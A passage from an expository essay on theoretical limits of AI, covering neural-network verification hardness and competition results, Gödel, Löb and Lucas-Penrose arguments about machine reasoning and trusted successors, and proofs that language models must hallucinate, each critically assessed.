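Still, this is a worst-case result about a whole class of networks. If P ≠ NP, an assumption discussed below, then for every fast verifier there is some ReLU network and some linear property that it gets wrong or cannot settle. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, so the proof doesn't show how hard it is to check a network trained to recognise road signs.

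### What verifiers can check

Katz and colleagues expected their method to be slow in the worst case. It solves the linear part of the problem first and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when necessary. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, but Katz and colleagues used their method to prove several properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. These included that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course.

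Verification tools have improved considerably since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It computes upper and lower bounds on what each unit can output over a region of inputs, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose to settle it. Within a small region many ReLUs are always on or always off, so the number of cases is often far below the worst case.

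| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is correct for a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to some or all of 150,528 input values do not change the label | 18 of 18 |
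| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in each colour value do not change the label | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers chosen to be difficult | Not listed | The same, for changes of up to 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 38 of 60 |

Some ACAS Xu problems originally took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Four tools also solved every problem in another set of 100, which encoded 3-SAT formulas as networks, much as the hardness proof does. Those formulas had at most 100 variables, which is small for modern solvers, so the result is consistent with the theorem. But it shows that "NP-hard" is a poor guide to whether a problem of a given size can be solved.

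A network's size alone is also a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The winner settled every VGG-16 problem but only 62% of those for transformers with about a two-thousandth as many parameters. Transformers are the architecture behind language models, and the ones in the competition had only two or three layers. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that figure may be unreliable. The organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers of this set had already removed the images for which they could find one. On other problem sets, ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

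Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, as was done for the difficult image classifiers that Kaulen trained and contributed. One of them labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly. α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of all the test images as both correctly labelled and robust to small changes, and ran out of time on 6.6%. As with the seL4 kernel, designing a system to be verified helps, although a third of the images still lack a certificate.

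### From verified properties to "is safe"

All the properties in the competition are precise conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, and most concern small changes around a particular example. The two sentence classifiers come closest to people's concerns about chatbots. One detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical queries. A larger language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier then checks whether the small classifier gives the right label throughout a box containing the numbers for several paraphrases. In 662 of the 1,080 cases, the classifier gave a wrong label somewhere in the box.

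Even the successful proofs do not cover the larger model that produced the numbers, or any paraphrase that falls outside the box. They also mostly treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the computer rounds at each step. Ladner and colleagues had to change their rules for counterexamples because rounding can decide borderline cases.

Nobody has defined "safe" with a condition as precise as the distances and speeds in ACAS Xu, and without one there is no verification problem for the hardness theorem to apply to. A much faster verifier would not supply that definition, though it would help with robustness and perhaps with some narrow rules about what an agent may do.

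### Agarwal's trilemma

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) combined the hardness result with an argument about testing. Agarwal concluded that no verifier can be all three of sound, complete and tractable (fast on every system) when alignment means correct behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs, but argues that any two of these properties are achievable together.

The hardness part of the argument is sound within its limits. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time verifier gives the right answer for every ReLU network and every linear property. Agarwal appeals to Rice's theorem for architectures that can run any program, but acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models.

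The argument about testing is weaker. Agarwal illustrates it with a system that has a single parameter *θ* between 0 and 1. The system outputs 1 for inputs above *θ* and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if *θ* is at most 0.05. Systems with *θ* = 0.04 and *θ* = 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests no input in that range cannot tell the aligned system from the misaligned one. Any *n* tests leave an untested interval at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide.

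This is correct for a verifier that only submits inputs and looks at the outputs. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and a verifier that can read *θ* only needs to compare it with 0.05. Agarwal also argues that the testing barrier would remain even if P = NP, but Sälzer and Lange's result implies the opposite for linear properties of ReLU networks. If P = NP, a fast method would exist for deciding such a property over all of the infinitely many real-valued inputs, using the weights instead of testing inputs one at a time.

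The testing argument therefore applies to outside evaluators who can only query a model, and in practice to developers who cannot interpret the weights they have, but it does not establish a limit on verification in general. Gumbau Mezquita gives a similar example of a program that behaves well on every tested input.

Agarwal's account of what remains achievable is more useful than the trilemma, and most of it survives these objections:

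- Developers who give up guaranteed speed can use sound and complete verifiers on components of moderate size, such as embedded controllers.
- Developers who give up completeness can certify behaviour on a limited region of inputs. Agarwal notes that making sure the region covers real use may be harder than the verification.
- Developers who give up soundness can use statistical tests to limit the probability of approving a misaligned system. Agarwal places all current alignment evaluations here, with the added difficulty that they measure a stand-in for alignment.

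Agarwal also ran a small experiment in which a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs learned to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. A fast, sound method based on simple bounds certified this property for a smaller square covering 49% of the area, but was inconclusive once the area reached 64%. This mainly shows how loose simple bounds are, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the trilemma. Each ReLU switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. The network is linear within each region, so an ordinary computer could check them all exactly.

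Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim specify which requirement they relaxed, which inputs the guarantee covers, and what falls outside it. This is good advice whether or not the trilemma holds.

### Learning human-like behaviour from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and five colleagues used a hardness proof to make a much broader argument about AI. They claimed to prove that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition" is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Guerzhoy (2024) sets out their argument and explains why he thinks it fails in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*.

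They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. A learner receives samples from a distribution *D*, each pairing a situation with a behaviour, and a limit *K* on the length of the program it may produce. It must find a program *A* that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that suit situation *s*, and *n* is the size of the situation's description. The fraction is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random. The program therefore only has to beat random guessing by a margin *ε*(*n*), which may be small as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. The learner also doesn't have to succeed every time.

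The proof reduces another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, to this one. Somebody supplies samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels and promises that one of two things is true: either some short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Finding out which is true is known to be intractable. But anyone with a fast learner for AI-by-Learning could do it as follows:

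1. Give the learner the samples and let it produce a program.
2. Test that program on new samples.
3. If the program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". If repeated attempts never produce such a program, answer "chance".

A fast learner would therefore solve an intractable problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learner exists.

Guerzhoy's objection concerns *D*, which van Rooij and colleagues introduce as the distribution of human behaviour in various situations. In the proof, *D* can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from, because Perfect-vs-Chance allows all of them. Some look nothing like human behaviour, such as the outputs of a function designed to be impossible to predict. The proof shows that for every fast learner there is a distribution it fails on, but the conclusion about AI requires every fast learner to fail on the human distribution.

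The same reasoning would also imply that it is infeasible to learn tasks that machines can already learn. Guerzhoy points out that one could replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, without changing the mathematics, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. One could even substitute the task of telling whether an image is brighter than average grey, which is trivial to learn.

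Van Rooij and colleagues described their set-up as idealised in the learner's favour, so that the real task could only be harder. Guerzhoy replies that requiring success on every distribution makes the task harder in at least one respect, so the result is not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example), and learning methods succeed by being suited to the structure of their data.

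One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They can do more with pen and paper, but then the written steps become part of the behaviour, and seeing them makes the learner's task easier. He claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that he has shown it to be learnable.

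The record of trained systems by late 2026 strongly favours his side. The theorem's standard is only to beat chance. A language model choosing at random among 100,000 word fragments would be right once in 100,000 attempts, and current models predict human writing far better than that. They also do work that takes expert skill. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to create a program called Vibecheck in two months. It finished second in the 2026 verification competition, ahead of eleven other tools, as Ladner and colleagues report. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance, as Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem".

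These systems make it hard to believe that the theorem describes the task AI developers face. They don't refute it, since no single system can refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with the size of a problem. They also don't show that training will reproduce every human ability, or that models think as people do, which matters to cognitive scientists.

### Theorems that depend on unproved assumptions

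Most of the hardness results above are conditional. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that can be checked that quickly. As of early December 2026, nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. Sälzer and Lange prove without any assumption that verifying ReLU networks is as hard as 3-SAT, but their result rules out a fast method only if P ≠ NP. The argument of van Rooij and colleagues needs a similar assumption, extended to methods that use random choices.

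The assumption that P ≠ NP is seldom the weakest point in an argument about AI. Someone who accepts it can still doubt that a trained network resembles the worst case, or that human behaviour resembles an arbitrary distribution. If P turned out to equal NP, verification might become much faster, but that would not make the definition of "safe" any clearer.

An assumption can later be proved. Many results about how closely fast methods can approximate the best solution to an optimisation problem used to depend on the Unique Games Conjecture, which holds that a certain approximation problem is NP-hard. Researchers proved the conjecture with AI in October 2026, so those results now depend only on P ≠ NP.

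Other theorems, including some on the limits of inspecting models, assume that standard cryptography is secure. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, because a code is useful only if nearly every message is hard to decipher, not just the worst case. On 5 December 2026, the "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected.

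A theorem that assumes the security of a broken algorithm is still correct as an "if … then" statement, but it no longer supports any conclusion about real systems. Theorems that assume only that some secure method exists are less vulnerable, since a weakness in one algorithm does not break the others. Until the companies publish more, outsiders cannot tell which results rely on broken algorithms.

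## Gödel's theorems: machine reasoning, self-trust and trusted systems

Turing's theorem limits what programs can compute. Five years before it, in 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about what anyone can prove from a fixed set of axioms. Writers have used these theorems to argue that machines will never match human mathematicians, that an AI system could not trust its own successors, and that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and as capable as a person all at once.

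### The two theorems

A *formal system* consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving further sentences from them. Gödel's theorems apply to a formal system F that meets three hypotheses:

- F is *consistent*, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation.
- F is *effectively axiomatised*, meaning that a program can recognise the axioms and check whether a text is a valid proof.
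- F contains enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

The first theorem is that some sentences in F's language can be neither proved nor disproved in F (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). The second is that F cannot prove its own consistency.

The first theorem needs every one of these hypotheses. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so it leaves nothing unsettled. A system that took every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom would be consistent and complete, but no program could recognise its axioms. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication also has a complete set of axioms, which Mojżesz Presburger found in 1929.

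The proof of the first theorem goes roughly as follows:

1. Give every sentence and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text. Since checking a proof is mechanical, "*x* is the code of a proof of sentence number *y*" becomes a statement of arithmetic.
2. Use a diagonal argument to construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "no number is the code of a proof of G".
3. Suppose F proves G. Then some number is the code of that proof, and F can confirm this by calculation. F therefore also proves that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.
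4. In that case no number is the code of a proof of G, and G is true.

Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to show that F cannot refute G either. J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for that assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence in place of G.

The proof of the second theorem carries out this reasoning inside F, as Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems*. F then proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which no consistent F can do.

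Gödel's proof therefore shows that G is true only on the assumption that F is consistent. Raatikainen (2005), in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, concludes that people have exactly as much reason to believe G as to believe that F is consistent. He gives the example of the philosopher W. V. Quine, whose 1940 book presented a system called ML and ended with a proof of Gödel's theorem for it. Rosser later showed that ML was inconsistent, so its Gödel sentence was false.

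### Which AI systems the theorems cover

A trained network is not a formal system, because it turns inputs into outputs without axioms or rules of inference. It may answer "yes" to a question and "no" to a paraphrase of it. Such a contradiction would make every sentence provable in a formal system, but it does not change the network's other answers. One could define a formal system whose axioms are all the sentences a given model would affirm, but those sentences would almost certainly contradict one another, and Gödel's theorems do not apply to inconsistent systems.

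Gödel's theorems apply to a program that searches for proofs from fixed axioms, and they constrain an agent that acts only when it has proved that an action is acceptable. They also apply when a neural network writes proofs for a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies each step of a mathematical argument. There they limit what can be proved in the checker's logic, whether a network or a person writes the proofs.

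Even for these designs, incompleteness means only that some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved. Neither of Gödel's theorems gives any reason to think that "this agent never deletes a file" is one of them, though Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues appealed to Gödel as well as Turing when they argued that misalignment is inevitable. Engineers proved what they needed to about the seL4 kernel even though the logic they used is incomplete.

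### Lucas, Penrose and mathematical insight

The philosopher J. R. Lucas made the best-known argument from Gödel to the limits of machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, held that the theorem proves that "minds cannot be explained as machines". The argument runs:

1. Suppose a machine can establish everything that a human mathematician can. The sentences it establishes are the theorems of some formal system F.
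2. If F is consistent and contains arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore establish something that the machine cannot.

The third step fails. Gödel's reasoning establishes "if F is consistent, then G", and F proves that too. To conclude G, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. For elementary arithmetic, Raatikainen considers the evidence overwhelming. For some strong theories of sets, the evidence is only that the axioms seem to describe a coherent idea and that nobody has yet found a contradiction. A system that captured everything a mathematician can do would be far more complicated than these theories, and nobody could be sure that it was consistent. Turing had already rejected an argument of this kind in the late 1940s.

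The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists another objection, which uses the Whiteley sentence: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, while everyone else can see that it is true. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas reasons less well than they do. The sentence is a problem for him only because it is about him, and a machine's Gödel sentence is a problem for the machine in much the same way.

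The physicist Roger Penrose later devised a version that does not require anyone to inspect F. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of it. Suppose that F captures my reasoning. I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only truths, so F is sound. F′, which is F with the added assumption that I am F, is then also sound, so I know that its Gödel sentence is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, even though it was supposed to capture everything I can work out on this assumption.

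The argument depends on the premise "I know that I am sound". No consistent formal system of the relevant kind can prove even its own consistency, so a person who *was* such a system could not prove theirs either. The argument does support the conclusion drawn in the page on Calculemus, that if human reasoning is computable, then either it is unsound or people cannot know both what their reasoning powers are and that those powers are sound. This is not hard to accept, because mathematicians sometimes publish false proofs and nobody has a full description of how they think.

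AI systems now do mathematics that many people thought would require distinctively human insight. For example, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) recounts that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

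This undermines the practical conclusion many readers drew from Lucas's argument, that machines would never produce deep mathematics. It does not refute the argument itself, because Lucas accepted that machines can derive theorems within a formal system, and a Lean proof is such a derivation. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that every whole number passes a certain mechanical test, which is the logical form of a Gödel sentence. It could have been true but unprovable from the usual axioms, and the proof rules that out.

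Machines can carry out Gödel's reasoning too. Natarajan Shankar used a computer to check a proof of the first theorem in 1986. But if Lean's logic is consistent, no machine can use that logic to prove its consistency. People who accept the Riemann proof have other grounds for believing the logic is consistent, such as long experience with similar systems, and an AI system could rely on the same grounds.

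### Löb's theorem and the approval of successors

Gödel's second theorem causes a more specific difficulty for an AI system that approves changes to itself only by proof. The difficulty comes from a generalisation that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let F be a system that meets Gödel's hypotheses, and P any sentence. Löb's theorem states that if F proves "if F proves P, then P is true", then F proves P. It follows from Gödel's second theorem:

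1. Suppose F proves "if F proves P, then P".
2. Add "not P" to F as an axiom, and call the result F*. Then F* proves that F does not prove P.
3. If F does not prove P, adding "not P" to F cannot create a contradiction. F* can carry out this reasoning, so F* proves that F* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, F* must be inconsistent.
5. Since adding "not P" to F leads to a contradiction, F proves P.

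F can therefore vouch for its own proofs of P only if it already proves P.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff derived an obstacle to self-improvement from this theorem. Their argument concerns an agent that takes an action only after proving in F that the action is safe. The agent is deciding whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule and also uses F.

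1. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take an action only if F proves that the action is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
3. It therefore needs to prove, for each action the successor might take, "if F proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, F proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. If F proved it for every action, F would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

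The agent therefore cannot give general approval even to an exact copy of itself. It could approve a successor whose every action it had checked in advance, but then building a more capable successor would have little point. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean Principle" requires an account of trust to work even when the agent cannot predict what its successor will do. The agent could also use a stronger system that proves F sound and approve a successor that uses F. But that successor's own successor would need a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

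The derivation is valid, but its assumptions describe a kind of agent that AI companies do not build. Language models do not act only on proofs, and developers approve new models after testing them. The obstacle also limits only what the agent itself can prove. Engineers who believe that F is sound, as nearly everyone believes of ordinary arithmetic, can conclude that the copy is safe. But limiting the agent's memory is not enough to remove the obstacle, because versions of Löb's theorem also hold for reasoners that can search only proofs of limited length.

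### Probabilities instead of proofs

According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics, because it assigns a probability of 1 to every logical consequence of what an agent knows, even if the proof would take centuries to find.

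*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day as a slow process produces proofs. The probability of a sentence is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Traders are programs that buy and sell these shares and must compute their trades in polynomial time. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader that risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profits.

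Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this condition has several consequences for self-trust. Suppose the algorithm reasons about arithmetic, and arithmetic is consistent. Then for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the algorithm's probability on day *n* that no proof of length up to *f*(*n*) leads to a contradiction approaches 1 as *n* grows. Its probability for the unrestricted sentence "arithmetic is consistent" never approaches 0 or 1. The algorithm therefore learns to trust arithmetic in any particular use without proving that arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem shows cannot be proved within arithmetic itself.

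The algorithm can also handle self-referential sentences, such as "on day *n*, the price of this sentence will be below 80 cents". If traders can tell that the price will be below 80 cents, the share is worth $1 and they buy. If they can tell that it will be higher, the share is worthless and they sell. Over a sequence of such sentences, the price settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below that.

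The result most relevant to successors is roughly that, conditional on later giving a sentence a probability above *p*, the algorithm now gives that sentence a probability of at least about *p*. This is a probabilistic counterpart of "if F proves that an action is safe, then it is safe". F can prove that statement only for actions it already proves safe. The exact version of the result allows for paradoxical sentences, for which the algorithm can predict that its later probabilities will be wrong.

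The algorithm does not solve the practical problem. It does not choose actions, it uses computing power very inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Demski and colleagues studied whether agents that maximise expected utility would choose to modify themselves. They assume that an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good alternative that produces the same outward behaviour without it. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

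They find this result "not very satisfying", since such an agent makes only one decision and never has to trust a later one. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, they add an assumption that its separate choices are never badly coordinated, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". So Löb's theorem does not show that self-improving agents must lose their safeguards, but there is still no proof that a realistic agent would keep them. A proof that an agent does not want to change itself would also be reassuring only if the agent was safe to begin with.

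### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A recent theorem puts people in the position of the outsider who can vouch for a system. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, which appeared at the computer science conference FORC in 2026, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define them as follows:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know". If it uses random choices, it must have no chance at all of giving a wrong answer.
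- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system is *human-level* if, for every problem to which some human has a provably correct solution, it has at least some chance of solving the problem.

The main problem they consider is whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input. In the simplest case, the AI system A always halts and makes no random choices. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program, which they call the Gödel program, that does this:

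1. Run A on the text of the Gödel program itself.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answered "well-behaved", the program would loop forever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so the program always stops. Anyone who trusts A can prove this way that the program is well-behaved, even though A can never give that answer.

The full proof also covers systems that use random choices or sometimes fail to halt. It constructs a new program that checks a record of A's work instead of running A. The new program takes as input a program P and a *trace*, a step-by-step record of A's work on P. If the trace is genuine and ends with "well-behaved", the new program runs P on that same input and returns P's output with the word "Not" in front. Otherwise, it returns 0. If A is accurate, P halts whenever such a trace exists, so the new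 program always halts. But if A ever certified the new program, we could run the new program on its own text and the trace of that certification. Its output would then have to equal itself with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

The proof is correct, but its result depends largely on the definition of trust. Without assuming anything about A, people can prove that if A is accurate, the program is well-behaved. A can prove this too. People who trust A are also allowed to assume that A is accurate, so they can conclude that the program is well-behaved. If A made the same assumption about itself and acted on it, A would answer "well-behaved", the program would loop, and the assumption would be false. People can safely make the assumption because the program does not depend on their answer.

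In the simplest case, people don't need to trust A. They can run the program, watch A answer "don't know", and see the program stop. Their advantage is that they answer after A has answered. A second AI system would have the same advantage and could certify A's Gödel program just as a person can.

One such program is enough to show that A is not "human-level", because the definition requires A to match people on every problem, including problems built from A's own code to make A's answer wrong. People would fail a similar test. Suppose a program phones a careful mathematician named Alice, asks her whether the program will halt, and loops forever if she answers "yes". Alice cannot correctly answer "yes", but a colleague who trusts her can prove that the program halts. By this standard, Alice does not reason at the level of her colleague, and the colleague would fail the same test if their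 roles were reversed.

Panigrahy and Sharan state that their result does not rule out systems that are accurate, trusted and human-level in looser senses that could still be useful. They describe it as a worst-case result and accept that a system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they do not claim that human reasoning is superior to AI in general. They consider retraining A to recognise its Gödel program, but point out that the new version of A would have a new Gödel program.

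The theorem covers any program A, including a trained network, and it still holds when running time is limited. For any time limit *T*, there is a program on which an accurate A must answer "don't know" unless A runs for nearly *T* steps. Yet a short proof, which assumes that A is accurate, shows that this program does not halt within *T* steps. Little follows from the theorem about current language models, because they are not accurate in the required sense. They usually choose words at random, giving almost every option some chance, so they nearly always have some chance of answering wrongly.

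The theorem is more relevant to verifiers. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to other semantic properties, such as never entering a "harmful" state. An accurate system is then a sound verifier, and the theorem shows that it must be incomplete. Rice's theorem already implied this for verifiers that always answer. The new result adds a specific harmless program that the verifier cannot approve, and a short argument that anyone who trusts the verifier can use to conclude that the program is harmless.

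They also relax the requirement of perfect accuracy. Their *calibrated* system may answer "halts" on some runs and not on others. If it gives that answer with probability *p* greater than 0, the program's own chance of halting must be within 0.25 of *p*, and a matching rule applies to "does not halt". To defeat a calibrated system that always halts, they write a program that runs it many times on the program's own text, estimates whether *p* is above or below 0.5, and does the opposite:

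| Chance that A answers "halts" | What the program does | Is A calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Loops with probability at least 0.99 | No |
| Exactly 0.5 | Halts with probability at most 0.1, because the estimate rarely settles | No |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | Halts with probability at least 0.99 | No |
| 0 | Halts with probability at least 0.99 | Possibly |

A calibrated system therefore never answers "halts", even though the program almost always halts. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must always answer "don't know", but their definition would also allow it to occasionally answer "does not halt".

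This requirement is stricter than ordinary calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain, which is a fact about many forecasts together. Panigrahy and Sharan require the probability to be nearly right for each program separately, even one that measures the system's answers to contradict them. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues gives probabilities close to 80% to its paradoxical sentences. Each of those sentences is either true or false, so the probability is often far off for a single sentence, but no efficient trader can find a pattern in the algorithm's errors to exploit.

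## Proofs that language models must hallucinate

A language model *hallucinates* when it produces a plausible statement that is false, such as an invented court case or a wrong birthday. In 2024 two groups published similar-sounding proofs, one that hallucination is inevitable and the other that calibrated language models must hallucinate. The inevitability proof is a diagonal argument much like Turing's proof about the halting problem, and it implies very little about real models. The proof about calibrated models concerns facts that are rare in the training data, and researchers have tested its predictions.

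### A world built to contradict the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) compares a model with a *ground-truth function* f, which gives exactly one correct answer to every possible input. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, there is at least one input on which its answer differs from f's. One such answer at each stage is enough, even if it is right and differs from f's only in wording.

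The proof puts the models in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each question. It then chooses f so that its answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, its answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on:

| | Capital of France? | Capital of Peru? | 5 + 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Paris** | Lima | 12 |
| Model 2 | Lyon | **Lima** | 12 |
| Model 3 | Paris | Cusco | **12** |
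| "Correct" answer according to f | Rome | Oslo | 40 |

The answers in bold are all right in our world but wrong in the world that f describes, so every model on the list hallucinates there. Any rule for choosing a different answer works. Xu and colleagues suggest taking the next string in a fixed list of all strings, so f's answers need not relate to France or Peru.

A small change to the rule makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions. Now f's answer to question 10 differs from those of models 1 to 10, its answer to question 11 differs from those of models 1 to 11, and so on. Model 10 is then wrong about question 10 and every later question.

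The list can be any collection of models that a program can generate one after another, such as all models that run in polynomial time. Each stage of each model's training gets its own row. The list can also contain just one model, so for every model there is a possible world in which that model gives infinitely many wrong answers.

### From the formal world to the real one

Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because the formal world "is a part of the real world". This bridge premise fails because the theorem shows only that, for any model or list of models, there is a possible world in which they hallucinate. It gives no reason to think that ours is such a world. Similarly, for any weather forecaster, there is a possible climate in which it rains whenever she predicts sunshine, but we can't infer her record in the actual climate from that.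 The theorem also covers every program that always halts, including a pocket calculator, which would be wrong in a world where 2 + 2 is 5.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version, in which there is a single set of correct answers on which every computable model hallucinates. But no program can compute those answers, because a program that did would itself be a model that never hallucinates. To apply this version to chatbots, one would have to argue that the answers people want from them are also uncomputable.

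Xu and colleagues' argument from specific tasks that provably require a lot of computation applies more directly to real models. One such task is to list every string of length *n* in a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ of them, more than 10¹⁵ when *n* is 50, so no model that runs in polynomial time can complete the list for every *n*. This limit is real, but a model that replies "that list is too long for me to write out" has not hallucinated in the ordinary sense, though it has under their definition because f allows only one correct answer.

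Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, makes the same complaint about the definition, although he too thinks hallucination is inevitable. He adds that a real model has only finitely many possible inputs, so it cannot be wrong about infinitely many of them. He also argues that developers with enough data and resources could in theory include every case in the training set.

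Xu and colleagues accept that a model cannot hallucinate if it never answers, and that their theorem does not apply when a model gets information about the correct answers from a source other than training examples, such as a database or search engine. Many chatbots now use such sources. Xu and colleagues also advise against relying on an unaided language model for safety-critical decisions. This may well be right, but the evidence for it has to come from measurements of how often models make mistakes.

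### Infinitely many errors with a small probability

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still have only a tiny chance of being asked one of them. Suppose people ask question 0 with probability 1/2, question 1 with probability 1/4, question 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is right on questions 0 to 19 and wrong on all the others is wrong on infinitely many questions, but the probability that it gets the next question wrong is 1/2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

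Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can always achieve something like this. There is a single training method that, given enough data, brings the probability of hallucinating on a new question below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers are. They allow each question to have several acceptable answers, and they make two main assumptions about the training data:

- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask.
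- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.

To determine in advance how much data is enough, developers also need to know something about how long the questions are, such as that at least 99.5% of them have at most ten characters.

The proof uses rote memorisation. The model stores every question in the training data with its answer, and returns an empty string for any other question. A large enough training set will include nearly every short question that people ask with any frequency, and the proof assumes that long questions are rare.

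The amount of data is enormous. With an alphabet of *A* characters, a length limit of *n* that covers all but a fraction *ε*/2 of questions, and a target error rate of *ε*, it is sufficient to have

*m* > (2*A*ⁿ⁺¹ / *ε*) × ln(*A*ⁿ⁺¹ / *ε*)

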